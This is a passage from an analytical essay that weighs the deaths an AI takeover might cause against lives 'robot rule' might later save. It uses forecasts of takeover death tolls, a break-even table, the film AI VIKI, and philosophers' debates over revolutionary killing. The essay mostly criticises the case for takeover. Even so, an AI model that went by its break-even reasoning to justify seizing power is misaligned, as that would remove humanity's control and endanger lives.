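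Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier post on the same question, put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Both sides of the debate have to argue from how people behave or from theories about machine motives, because nobody can observe machines with that much power.

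In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range because he expects either few people to die or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so either they would stop the machines early or the machines would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains limit deaths while they function, but once they fail, deaths can rise sharply. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs rationally, since current systems that defy people often seem to be hallucinating or playing a malicious character.

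Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a few survivors, kept as if in a zoo. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He seems to count an outcome as a takeover only if more than 1% of people die. Those outcomes have a combined probability of 37%, and if the 8% outcome kills half of all people on average, the average share killed across them is 33/37, or 89%. By that definition, an AI takeover that killed 50 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population, would not count. Averaged over all his outcomes, about a third of people die.

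### What the surveys measure

Expert surveys are of limited help because many of them ask about loss of control and death together. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who expected machines to govern a healthy population forever could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

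In MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years on current trends. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026), so the forecast could come true without any deaths.

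Other forecasts cover only deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a later revision, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The catastrophe did not have to involve a takeover, so a war between human governments might count if AI caused it. A takeover that killed 700 million people would not count because it would fall below the 10% threshold.

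*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, separates control from death more clearly. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the risks for eight weeks. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, but its median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was only 20%. The sceptics' medians were 2450 and 0.12%, partly because they expected killing every human to remain difficult even for advanced AI. So even the worried group seems to have thought that machines could displace people without wiping them out. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how common that view is.

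### How far the range moves the break-even time

The table applies the break-even formula to some of these tolls. One column uses the invented example's figure of 1 million lives a year. The other uses 5 million, which includes the 0.1% yearly danger of extinction under human rule and assumes the same 50% chance that robot rule works.

| Transition deaths | Origin of the figure | 1 million saved a year | 5 million saved a year |
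|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Invented, for a mostly peaceful handover | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| 50 million | The invented takeover | 50 years | 10 years |
| 800 million | Threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey | 800 years | 160 years |
| 2.5 billion | Low end of de Garis's trend | 2,500 years | 500 years |
| 4 billion | Greenblatt's average | 4,000 years | 800 years |
| Everyone | Extinction | Never | Never |

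The row for Greenblatt makes the takeover look better than it should. His average includes a 25% chance that nobody survives to benefit, and reducing the yearly savings by a quarter to account for this raises the time needed to offset the deaths from 4,000 years to about 5,300. The machines in his scenario also have no plan to save lives, so there might be no savings at all.

If Levin is right, an average death toll is misleading. A takeover that killed less than 1% of people, or fewer than 80 million, would break even within 80 years even in the slower column, but one that killed nearly everyone would never break even. Whether the machines care about people and are strong enough to win without a long fight would therefore matter more than whether the new order lasts 50 years or 100.

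## How political thinkers defended and attacked revolutionary killing

Defenders of revolutions weighed early deaths against later gains long before anyone tried to estimate how many people a machine takeover might kill. Many complained that their critics counted only the deaths the revolution caused. A revolution kills in public and within a few years. The old regime may kill more people through hunger, forced labour and war, but so slowly that the deaths come to look natural. On this view, anyone who counts transition deaths against a revolution should also count baseline deaths against the old regime.

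### The dead of the old order

Mark Twain's comic novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889) compares the deaths in the French Revolution with those under the old order. The narrator, a superintendent at an American arms factory, wakes up in King Arthur's England and meets farmers who are free in name only. They need their lord's permission to leave his estate, harvest his grain without pay, and lose much of their own crop to him, the Church and the king. They remind the narrator of France before 1789. He says France had two Reigns of Terror, and that people have learned to shudder only at the one that killed ten thousand people in a matter of months, and not at the one that killed a hundred million over a thousand years.

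Twain's hundred million deaths in a thousand years come to 100,000 a year. If the revolution killed 10,000 people and ended those deaths completely, it took about five weeks to save as many people as it killed. His figures are rhetoric, and the larger one includes people who died slowly of "hunger, cold, insult, cruelty, and heart-break". But even if the revolution killed ten times as many people as he said, and the old order a tenth as many, it would have taken only ten years.

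The argument's weak point is its assumption that the revolution ended deaths from hunger and cold. French people went on dying of both after 1789, so only the deaths that the revolution prevented should count in its favor.

Twain's narrator is also defending a revolution meant to let people choose their rulers. In the same chapter he asks the farmers whether a nation in which every man had a vote would choose to let one family rule it forever. One of them answers that stealing a nation's "will and preference" must be the first of all crimes, and the narrator decides he could start a revolution with this man. Robot rule would take that choice away. At the end of the novel, the Church and the knights turn against the narrator's reforms. He and a few dozen followers kill 25,000 knights with electric fences, a flood and machine guns, but the bodies trap the victors and the old order survives.

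The American sociologist Barrington Moore made a scholarly version of the comparison in 1966. He took an estimate of about 40,000 deaths in the French Terror, four times Twain's figure, and divided it by a population of about 24 million, which gives roughly 0.16%. He doubted that preventable hunger and injustice had killed a much smaller share of people under the old regime, though he admitted that he was guessing. Moore also considered the harm done where revolutions never happened. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* sums up his view by saying that revolution has "gargantuan human costs, but so has its absence". In Germany and Japan, the traditional elites kept power while the economy modernised, and Moore counted the victims of fascism as part of that harm.

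This kind of argument needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the revolution or war. Moore gives a good one for American slavery in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. He rejects the view that slavery would have died out without the Civil War, making the war unnecessary. Plantations were profitable, and even slave states that stayed in the Union resisted Lincoln's offer to compensate owners who freed their slaves, so he had to drop the plan. Owners in the Deep South had more to lose, so they were unlikely to give up slavery peacefully.

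Moore's German and Japanese cases are weaker because decades passed between the revolutions that didn't happen and the wars of the 1930s, and many other decisions in that time could have prevented those wars. Moore also did not excuse everything that revolutionaries did. He found it revolting that revolutionary dictatorships had used terror against ordinary people who were victims of the old order.

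In the same year the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1966), in *Ethics and Revolution*, tried to turn the comparison into a test that he called a historical calculus. It compares the people whom the existing society sacrifices in war and peace, and the resources that society wastes while their needs go unmet, with the revolution's chance of reducing the number of victims. Revolutionaries must show that this chance is real and that their means suit the goal. Marcuse ruled out cruelty, arbitrary violence and indiscriminate terror under any circumstances, because they destroy the freedom the revolution is meant to achieve. He conceded that adding up victims like this was inhuman, but said that history was inhuman in the same way.

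Marcuse regarded a better future as "a demand, not an inevitability", as Cohen puts it in *Critical Theory*, so revolutionaries had to prove their case. In *The Ethics of Terrorism and Revolution*, Goertzel (1988) stresses that seizing power was not enough for Marcuse; a revolution also had to advance freedom and happiness. He contrasts this with W.H. Nielsen's simpler test, that a revolution is justified if it saves more lives from hunger and disease than it takes. The break-even formula for robot rule is close to Nielsen's test. It would not satisfy Marcuse, who would also count the loss if a government kept people alive by ending their freedom.

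Goertzel accepts the principles behind both tests but thinks they are much harder to apply than their supporters expected. Most of the Latin American revolutions these writers favoured failed, and some of the Marxist revolutions that won power caused more suffering than would have occurred without them. He concludes that, given the high death tolls, anyone who claims to be acting for the common good bears a heavy burden of proof.

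### Popper's alternative to revolution

Twain's comparison offers two options, living with the old order or overthrowing it. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued for a third in "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 lecture. He wanted governments to pick out the worst evils, such as hunger, disease and unemployment, and fight each one directly, rather than design an ideal society and work towards it.

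Popper argued that trying to build an ideal society leads to violence even if the people who want it are kind. No scientific method can show which ideal is right, so people with rival ideals cannot settle their differences by argument, and each group has to convert or crush the others. Building the new society also takes a long time, and people may change their minds about what they want before it is finished, which would make the earlier sacrifices pointless. The builders can prevent this only by suppressing criticism. Fighting a known evil such as hunger is different, because people agree far more easily about what is terrible than about what is ideal, and they can see fairly soon whether a measure has worked. Popper added that no generation should suffer for the sake of a later one's happiness.

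VIKI shares the goal Popper recommended but does not follow his method. It promises to stop wars and killings, the sort of evils he had in mind, and it has no blueprint for a happy society. But he wanted people to discuss one reform at a time, try it, and drop it if it failed. A machine that takes all power to prevent war makes the largest possible change in one step, and nobody can vote to reverse it. Popper did accept violence against a tyranny, provided the rebels wanted to establish a democracy.

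Moore's evidence about slavery is a problem for Popper. Slavery was as concrete an evil as any, yet reformers' attempts to abolish it gradually, with compensation, failed even in states that had sided with Lincoln. The third option, gradual reform, is therefore not always available. But to justify a revolution, its defenders have to show that reform was unavailable in that particular case, and they can't show this by comparing the new order with the old one.

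They also have to show that the revolution is likely to succeed. Crooked Timber's *You say you want a revolution (updated)* (2011) claims that most attempts fail and leave the oppressed worse off, and that winners who cling to power usually end up running a reactionary dictatorship. The exceptions, according to the post, were mostly cases where the old regime collapsed on its own and the new rulers did not try too hard to keep power. Robot rule would probably not be one of these exceptions, since its defenders need it to last for decades.

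### Trotsky and Dewey on ends and means

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the Russian Civil War, defended revolutionary killing and had ordered it himself. In April 1937, while he was living in exile in Mexico, a commission under the American philosopher John Dewey held hearings there on the charges that Stalin's courts had brought against him, and it cleared him. Trotsky published "Their Morals and Ours" in the magazine *The New International* in February 1938, Dewey criticised it in the same magazine that August, and Trotsky wanted to reply but never found the time (Novack 1965).

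In *Their Morals and Ours*, Trotsky begins with a war in which his critics already accepted killing. Socialists everywhere supported the Spanish Republic against Franco. Trotsky argues that a modern civil war kills old people and children, so anyone who wanted the Republic to win had accepted those deaths. He adds that one cannot judge the two sides of such a war by their acts alone, because a slave-owner who uses violence to put a man in chains is not the moral equal of a slave who uses violence to break them.

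Trotsky still set limits on what revolutionaries may do. He wrote that an end justifies a means, but that the end needs a justification too. For a Marxist, an end is justified if it increases people's power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others. The means must also lead to that end, so he opposed peacetime assassinations, which he thought did not work and could not replace a mass movement with a few heroes. He likewise rejected attempts to "make the masses happy without their participation", which fairly describes VIKI's plan. Robot rule might technically abolish the power of some people over others, but only by giving machines power over everyone.

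Like Trotsky, Dewey thought that only consequences could justify a means. But in Dewey (1938), *John Dewey on Their Morals and Ours*, he objects that Trotsky does not examine the consequences. Dewey distinguishes the end people hope to achieve from the end their actions bring about. Only the second can justify the means, and finding out what it will be takes an open-minded study of every method that might work. Trotsky instead deduces his method, class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Dewey compares him to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to look further.

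Dewey accepted that class struggle might be the best method, but he thought someone would have to show that by looking at its results. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* also takes this demand for evidence to be his main objection, and notes that he did not object to judging means by their ends.

Trotsky's defence of his own record supports Dewey's point. In 1919 he issued a decree allowing the Bolsheviks to take disloyal commanders' relatives hostage. He accepts full responsibility for it and says it led to hardly any executions. He then claims that the revolution would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives if it had been less generous from the beginning. He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to imagine what could have counted as evidence against it. Goertzel cites a similar lapse in Trotsky's history of the Russian Revolution, where Trotsky dismisses the question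 of whether the revolution was worthwhile as "theological".

Trotsky insisted that Stalin's terror was a reaction against the revolution and did not grow out of it. But Victor Serge, a revolutionary on Trotsky's own side, admitted in *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* (1940) that the germs of Stalinism were already present in Bolshevism's heroic period. The Marxist political theorist Norman Geras later found Trotsky's criteria insufficient to determine what revolutionaries may not do, as Johnson explains in *On Norman Geras's 'Our Morals'*.

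Dewey's objection applies with little change to VIKI, which deduces from the First Law and a forecast that it should take over. Nothing in the film suggests that it first tried warning people or refusing to help them make weapons.

### Waiting for the verdict of history

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty doubted that anyone could settle these questions in advance. His *Humanism and Terror* (1947) was partly a reply to Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which an old Bolshevik confesses to crimes he did not commit. Merleau-Ponty argued that liberal countries also live by violence, through their colonies, their wars and their treatment of the poor, so people can choose only between kinds of violence. He thought revolutionary violence might be the better kind if it led to a society in which people treat one another as human beings and violence dies out.

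Merleau-Ponty thought that whether revolutionary violence is justified becomes clear only later. His example was France in 1940, when collaborators could tell themselves that they were accepting the inevitable and those who joined the Resistance were gambling. The Allied victory made the collaborators traitors and the resisters heroes, although neither group had known how the war would end. He thought we might judge the Soviet Union's treatment of its opponents in a similar way, but he did not say that the results had justified it. He found the evidence discouraging but wanted to go on waiting, a position he gave up in *Adventures of the Dialectic* in 1955.

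Merleau-Ponty's view confuses acting well with being lucky. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. In the invented example, with its 50% chance of success, his view would make the same decision heroic or criminal depending on luck. It also doesn't help anyone make the decision, because people must choose before they know which revolutions will succeed. Goertzel makes this point about the idea that success justifies violence.

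In a famous 1994 exchange, Michael Ignatieff asked the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who had been a communist since his youth, about the deaths under Stalin's rule. Ignatieff asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people might have been justified if the "radiant tomorrow" had actually arrived. Hobsbawm answered, "Yes." The Jack Miller Center's *Eric Hobsbawm* recounts the exchange in an excerpt from an article by David A. Bell.

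In Bell's account, Hobsbawm had just said "Probably not" when Ignatieff asked whether the costs could be justified as things turned out. West's *Why do we indulge the crimes of the Left?* prints an earlier part of the conversation, in which Hobsbawm gives that reply to a different question, whether he would have given up communism in 1934 if he had known that millions were dying. West's version is probably more accurate, because Bell's quotation joins the words to a remark that comes several sentences later in the dialogue. Hobsbawm's explanation was that mass murder and suffering were everywhere at the time, so even a chance of a new world "would still have been worth backing".

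He also called the sacrifices excessive and unnecessarily great, which is hard to reconcile with his "Yes". If many of the deaths were unnecessary, the new world could have come about without them, so its success could have justified at most the deaths needed to create it.

On the radio programme *Desert Island Discs*, Sue Lawley asked Hobsbawm whether communism had been worth millions of lives. He replied that people had felt the same way about fighting the Second World War. When she objected that killing in war is different from killing your own people, he said, "Dead is dead." Maume (2012) recounts the exchange in *Archive on 4* and adds that Hobsbawm denied having known about the killing at the time, though the historian Anne Applebaum did not believe him. "Dead is dead" is adequate for counting casualties, but as a moral principle it would make a murderer no worse than someone who kills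 in self-defence, and few people who approve of the war against Hitler believe that.

### A future that keeps receding

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen had attacked this kind of reasoning almost a century before. In *From the Other Shore*, written after the revolutions of 1848 had failed, he asked whom people were working for if the goal was always progress. He compared progress to Moloch, a god who demands human sacrifices. In his image, the god backs away as the workers approach and can promise them only that life will be beautiful after they are dead. He also compared the living to caryatids, columns carved as women, holding up a floor for other people to dance on. He thought an infinitely distant goal was a trap, and that workers should at least get their wages or some pleasure in the work.

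The calculation can get much worse if the goal keeps receding. The invented takeover kills 50 million people and then saves 1 million lives a year, so it breaks even after 50 years. Suppose instead that the machines spend the first 20 years putting down resistance, which kills another 1 million people a year, and only then start saving lives. The death toll rises to 70 million, and the takeover takes 90 years to break even. With each further delay, the rulers can say that stopping now would waste the deaths so far.

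Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, admired Herzen and took up his argument. Berlin had seen the Russian Revolution at age eight, and in Salmagundi's *Hottentots and Phobias* he says that anyone who had lived through it would have found it hard to join the communist party later. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he discusses the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. He observes that the deaths are certain and killing becomes a habit, but the ideal people died for does not appear.

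Isaiah Berlin blamed revolutionary killing on the belief in a final solution to all human problems. He argued that if such a solution were possible, any sacrifice to reach it would be justified, since it would benefit everyone forever. He denied that it was possible even in theory, because liberty, equality, mercy and justice are all real values that conflict, so any society must give up some of one to get more of another. He still accepted that people who are desperate enough may have to use coercion for a goal that is close at hand.

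A defender of robot rule could reply that if machines prevented murders and accidents from the first day, people who lived through the takeover would benefit and be able to see it. This is a good reply if the case for robot rule rests on preventing ordinary deaths. It does not help VIKI, whose main promise is to prevent humanity from destroying itself. Its subjects could not see a catastrophe that never happened, so even if VIKI were right, they would have to trust its account of what their sacrifices had achieved.

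### Camus and the killer who pays with his life

Albert Camus looked for a position between forbidding all revolutionary killing and permitting any amount of it. His play *The Just Assassins* (1949) is about a real group of Russian revolutionaries who killed Grand Duke Sergei in 1905. One of them, Kaliayev, is supposed to throw a bomb at the duke's carriage but sees two children inside and can't do it. His comrade Stepan angrily says that thousands of Russian children will go on starving because of Kaliayev's scruples. Dora, who made the bomb, replies that the whole human race would hate a revolution that killed children. Two days later Kaliayev finds the duke alone and kills him. He then refuses a pardon and is hanged.

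Stepan applies Twain's comparison to a single decision, and the play does not prove his arithmetic wrong. But it is not obvious that killing two children on their way to the theatre would have fed anyone. In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus argues more generally that revolutionaries could be driven to kill, but that killing remained inexcusable even then. Kaliayev accepts this by giving his own life for the one he takes. Camus contrasts him with later revolutionaries who killed on a large scale, expected to survive and justified the killing as the logic of history. Like Trotsky, Camus asks what justifies the end. He answers that the means do, because revolutionaries who use terror to reach a free society show what sort of society they are building.

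A killer's willingness to die is a poor test, on its own, of whether the killing is justified, because suicide bombers pass it. It does nothing for the victims, and it is unclear how a machine that can copy itself could pass it. The limit on whom one may kill is more useful. Kaliayev distinguishes the duke, who helped run the tyranny, from two children who happened to be in his carriage. A takeover that killed 50 million people could not avoid killing a great many who were as uninvolved as the children.

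### The facts, the future and the permission to kill

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Dewey did not object in principle to judging a revolution by its results, and good evidence that class struggle would free people without unacceptable harm might have satisfied him. Hobsbawm admitted that the Soviet Union had not created the new world. More evidence, such as how many people the old French regime let starve, could make Moore's argument more or less convincing to his readers.

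How much future people count matters less to these arguments than Herzen's images suggest. Herzen objected to using the living as supports for people born later, but he never said that those later people count for less. Twain's argument does not depend on future generations, because on his figures the French who survived the Terror would have been better off within weeks. Hobsbawm's depends on them more, because a new world that took decades to build would mainly have benefited people who were not yet born when the killing took place. Popper thought that one person's happiness could not make up for another's misery. That is an effective reply to anyone who promises a radiant tomorrow, but it is less effective against robot rule, where the promised benefit is fewer deaths and the comparison is therefore between some people's misery and other people's.

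Ignatieff's question to Hobsbawm was revealing because he assumed success, which left only the moral question of whether one may kill millions of people to achieve it. Hobsbawm said yes. Camus would have said no, and evidence from Soviet history could not settle their disagreement.

Few of the other defenders relied on numbers alone. Trotsky appealed to the guilt of the slave-owner, and Twain to the debt the old order owed for its "slow tortures". This weakens premise 6, the appeal to past revolutions and wars. Many people who approve of a revolution accept only that the oppressed may fight their oppressors, and most of the people who died in a machine takeover would not have oppressed anyone.

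## What past revolutions and wars cost, and whether the killing produced the gains

Premise 6 also assumes that the revolutions and wars people now approve of saved more lives than they took. Testing this requires knowing how many people died and whether the later gains depended on their deaths. Estimates of the death tolls vary enormously depending on what historians include, and many of the gains had other causes or could have come in other ways.

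### Counting the dead

The American Revolution killed few people by later standards. In *The Toll of Independence* (1974), Howard Peckham put American military deaths at about 25,000, most of them from disease or in captivity. Edwin Burrows argued in *Forgotten Patriots* (2008) that more prisoners had died than Peckham thought, and put the total at about 35,000. Neither figure includes British and German soldiers. Smallpox killed far more people in those years. *Pox Americana* (2001), by Elizabeth Fenn, estimates about 130,000 deaths across North America. Moving armies helped spread the disease, but it also reached Mexico and the Pacific coast, so the war can't fairly be blamed for all of those deaths.

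For France, Moore used Donald Greer's 1935 estimate that 35,000 to 40,000 people were executed or died in prison during the Terror. That figure leaves out most of the victims of the civil war in the Vendée, a Catholic and royalist region in the west, where estimates of the dead range from just over 100,000 to about 250,000. David Gates estimates that about 5 million people died in the Napoleonic Wars, from 1803 to 1815. People can disagree about whether the Revolution is to blame for Napoleon, but anyone who credits it with the laws his armies brought to Germany should also count the deaths in his wars.

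Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and won independence as Haiti in 1804. Nobody kept reliable records of the dead. Rough population figures from before and after the war suggest a loss of about 150,000. The usual high estimate, about 350,000, includes 200,000 Black Haitians, 75,000 French soldiers, 45,000 British soldiers and 25,000 white colonists. The British figure is almost certainly too high, since it matches estimates of the army's losses in the whole Caribbean.

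The Bolsheviks' seizure of power in October 1917 killed very few people. The civil war that followed killed 7 to 10 million, mostly through hunger and disease, according to the historian Evan Mawdsley. A count that continues to 1938 also includes Stalin's famine and terror. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1931 to 1933, after the government had forced peasants onto collective farms. Soviet police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. That brings the total to between 13 and 17 million, not counting deaths in the labour camps.

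Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch estimate that there were 1.2 million battle deaths in the last phase of the Chinese civil war, from 1946 to 1949. By Mao's own figure, the new government then executed about 700,000 people as counter-revolutionaries. Far more died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside within a few years. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million, the figure Frank Dikötter gives in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). Andrew Walder estimates that the Cultural Revolution killed another 1.1 to 1.6 million.

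In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities in 1975 and tried to turn the whole country into a collective farm. The demographer Patrick Heuveline estimates that by early 1979 their rule had caused between 1.2 and 2.8 million more deaths than normal, from execution, starvation and disease combined, out of a population of about 8 million. Counting from 1970, to include the civil war that brought the Khmer Rouge to power, would add as many as 300,000 deaths.

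The American Civil War has the best recent estimate of deaths. The traditional figure of 618,222 rests on the assumption that Confederate soldiers died at the same rate as Union soldiers, because many Confederate records have not survived. In 2011 J. David Hacker used a 1% sample of census returns to estimate about 750,000 deaths, with an upper bound of 871,000. Barceló, Jensen and colleagues applied his method to every surviving return in *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (2024). They compared the gap between the death rates of native-born white men and women of military age in the 1860s with the same gap in the peacetime decades before and after, and found about 496,000 extra male deaths. After correcting for people the 1860 census had missed, and adding the deaths of foreign-born white men and 36,000 Black Union soldiers, they reached 698,000, with bounds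 of about 647,000 and 749,000.

That number misses some deaths too. The method uses women as the comparison group, so a fever that killed men and women equally doesn't change the result. It also leaves out freed slaves who died of hunger or disease outside the army. Barceló and colleagues show that death rates varied greatly by region, with about 13% of native-born white males aged 5 to 44 dying in the core Confederate states, against 5% in the core Northern ones.

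John Keegan's history of the Second World War gives 50 million deaths, while the highest country-by-country tallies reach 85 million. Much of the difference comes from China, where wartime famine is hard to separate from ordinary hunger, and from the Soviet Union. Stalin admitted to 7 million Soviet dead in 1946, Khrushchev later spoke of 20 million, and Russian demographers in the 1990s estimated about 27 million.

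| Event | Low count | High count | What accounts for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Revolution | 25,000 (Peckham) | 165,000 (Burrows plus Fenn) | Prisoners and the smallpox epidemic |
| French Revolution | 35,000 (Greer) | 5 million (Gates) | The Terror alone, or Napoleon's wars |
| Haitian Revolution | 150,000 (population figures) | 350,000 (usual losses added up) | Foreign soldiers and poor records |
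| Russian Revolution | 7 million (Mawdsley) | 17 million (with Davies and Wheatcroft, and police records) | Famine and executions under Stalin |
| Chinese Revolution | 1.2 million (Lacina and Gleditsch) | 48 million (with Mao's figure, Dikötter and Walder) | Executions, famine and the Cultural Revolution |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.2 million (Heuveline) | 2.8 million (Heuveline) | Uncertain population records |
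| American Civil War | 618,000 (traditional) | 871,000 (Hacker's upper bound) | Method; Barceló and colleagues give 698,000 |
| Second World War | 50 million (Keegan) | 85 million (highest tallies) | Famine, disease and revised Soviet losses |

Moving the end date of the Chinese Revolution from 1949 to 1976 multiplies its death toll by 40. The end date should depend on which gains one claims for the revolution. Someone who credits it with the rural clinics of the 1970s also has to count the famine, because it happened between 1949 and the 1970s.

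The totals also combine the deaths that both sides caused. Germany murdered about 6 million Jews, and those deaths were part of what the Allies were fighting to stop, not a result of their fighting. Many of the deaths in Haiti happened because France tried to retake the colony. In a machine takeover, by contrast, the machines would start the fighting, so they would be responsible for most of the deaths.

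### The French reforms in Germany

Judging whether the killing achieved anything requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Economists often make this estimate by comparing places that had a revolution with similar places that did not. French armies made such a comparison possible in Germany by occupying some territories and not others.

*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) covers 19 territories, eight of which France had ruled directly or through satellite states for three to 19 years. The French abolished the remaining feudal dues, the nobility's legal privileges, and the guilds, which had controlled who could practise a trade. They chose what to occupy mainly for military and ideological reasons, not because they foresaw which regions would industrialise, so if the occupied territories later grew faster, the reforms are a plausible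 cause.

Good income figures do not exist for the period, so the economists measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, about 44% of people in the occupied territories lived in such towns in 1900, compared with about 36% in the other territories. The main statistical model, which allows for earlier differences, implies that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to the share. But with only 13 territories in this part of the sample, the estimate for 1900 is not statistically significant on its own. Taken together, the estimates for the years after 1800 are borderline significant when larger territories count for more, and far from significant when all territories count equally.

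Acemoglu and colleagues were confident that the reforms did no long-run economic harm, but less confident that they did good. They also warned that, because the occupation had brought force and suffering, faster growth would not prove that it had made people better off. In the 2009 working paper behind the article, they found no advantage by 1850, and in some tests a slight disadvantage, so hardly anyone old enough to fight in the 1790s would have lived to see the gains.

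The economic historians Kopsidis and Bromley then challenged the dates in *The French revolution and German industrialization* (2015). They changed 31 of the 57 reform dates and dropped the abolition of serfdom, which had largely disappeared in western Germany before the French came. In the original data, the occupied territories had lived under the reforms an average of 16 years longer by 1850 than the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe. With the new dates, the gap was about four years. They concluded that coal explains German industrialisation better than Napoleon does.

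Their correction is less damaging for the Rhineland, which the French held longest. Even with the new dates, the reforms had been in force there for about 50 years by 1850, compared with no more than 39 in any unoccupied territory. The original article had also checked whether coal explained the results by leaving out the Ruhr, the best-known coal region, and the estimates barely changed.

More detailed data are harder to reconcile with a benefit from French rule. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, examined 447 Prussian counties, using measures such as teachers' incomes, labourers' wages and the share of people working outside farming. France had controlled 238 of these counties, but 204 of them lay in the west, which was already richer. Around 1800 the Rhineland had nine industrial regions, while central and north-eastern Prussia had none. Once Edwards allowed for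 these earlier differences, he found no favourable effect of French rule. When Acemoglu and his co-authors allowed for how far east each territory lay, their estimate of the benefit grew, but they had only 13 territories, and it is much easier to separate the effect of French rule from that of location with 447 counties.

The evidence that the French reforms made Germany richer is weak. Even if the reforms did, the studies do not show that they needed a revolution. Baden, which the French never occupied, adopted a version of the French civil code in 1810. Prussia announced the end of serfdom in 1807 and abolished guild restrictions in 1810. These rulers were partly reacting to France, and Prussia had just lost a war to it, so the reforms can't be called peaceful, but the rulers' own subjects did not have to overthrow them to get the reforms.

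### Whether Soviet growth needed Stalin

Soviet industrialisation is the standard example of a brutal policy that worked. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen presented the Soviet Union as one of the most successful developing countries of the 20th century, and argued that investment in heavy industry under Stalin raised both growth and living standards. In slides for a 2012 talk, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues reported that output per head rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, and that the share of the labour force working on farms fell from 74% to 54%.

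In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues asked how the economy would have developed without Stalin. Their model divides the economy into farming and everything else. They used data from 1885 to 1913 to estimate the barriers that kept workers and money from moving out of farming under the tsars, then projected the tsarist economy forward to 1940 and compared it with what actually happened.

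Stalin's economy did only slightly better than the tsarist trend. Sergei Guriev, one of the researchers, explains why in an interview, Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* Moving people from farms to factories should have produced an enormous gain. At the start, he says, farming employed 87% of workers but produced only 48% of output, so moving 20% of the workforce into industry would have raised output by 69% if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. It didn't, because Stalin's policies badly damaged productivity in both. (The potential gain is also sensitive to the data. If farming employed 74% of workers, as in the slides, the same sum gives about 27%.)

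The tsarist trend was a low standard. Income per head in the Russian Empire rose only about 50% between 1860 and 1913, and the country did not improve its position relative to others, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2022), in *New Russian Economic History*. Guriev and his co-authors mainly blame monopolies and barriers to new firms. They estimate that if the tsars had removed these, output per head in 1940 would have been about 50% higher than it was under Stalin. Russia would also have done much better with Japan's policies. Japan had been about as poor as Russia before 1913 and grew faster between the wars, but by the 1930s it was conquering its neighbours, so its record is not a bloodless alternative.

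All such projections are shaky because they assume that the tsarist economy would have kept to its old path through a world war and a global depression, and they can't show whether any tsar would have taken on the monopolists. Lenin's New Economic Policy, introduced in the 1920s, let peasants sell their grain, and a comparison with it doesn't require imagining Russia without the revolution. In Broadstreet's interview, Guriev agrees with Allen that forcing peasants onto collective farms did great harm, and that the Soviet economy would have done substantially better if it had kept the New Economic Policy. So even Allen, the scholar who thinks best of Soviet growth, doesn't think it needed collectivization, which led to the famine.

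The welfare estimates resemble the calculation for robot rule, with a loss first and a gain later. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that Stalin's policies caused a loss of 24% of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain of 16% afterwards. For an average consumer born in 1928, the net loss is 1%. These estimates leave out the harm from political repression, and average consumption doesn't measure what a person lost by starving to death in 1933.

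Consumption also doesn't capture the value of winning a war. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes this point about Magnitogorsk, a steel city that Stalin's government built deep in the interior, and calls its heavy industry a "priceless asset" for the world in the Second World War. This is the best argument for Stalin's programme, since a German victory would have been catastrophic, but it only supports building steelworks far from the border. A defender could add that the grain taken from peasants paid for imported machinery. The defender would then have to show that the state could not have obtained enough grain through purchases or taxes without causing a famine, and Allen's view of collectivisation suggests that it could have.

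### China's old elite and its death rate

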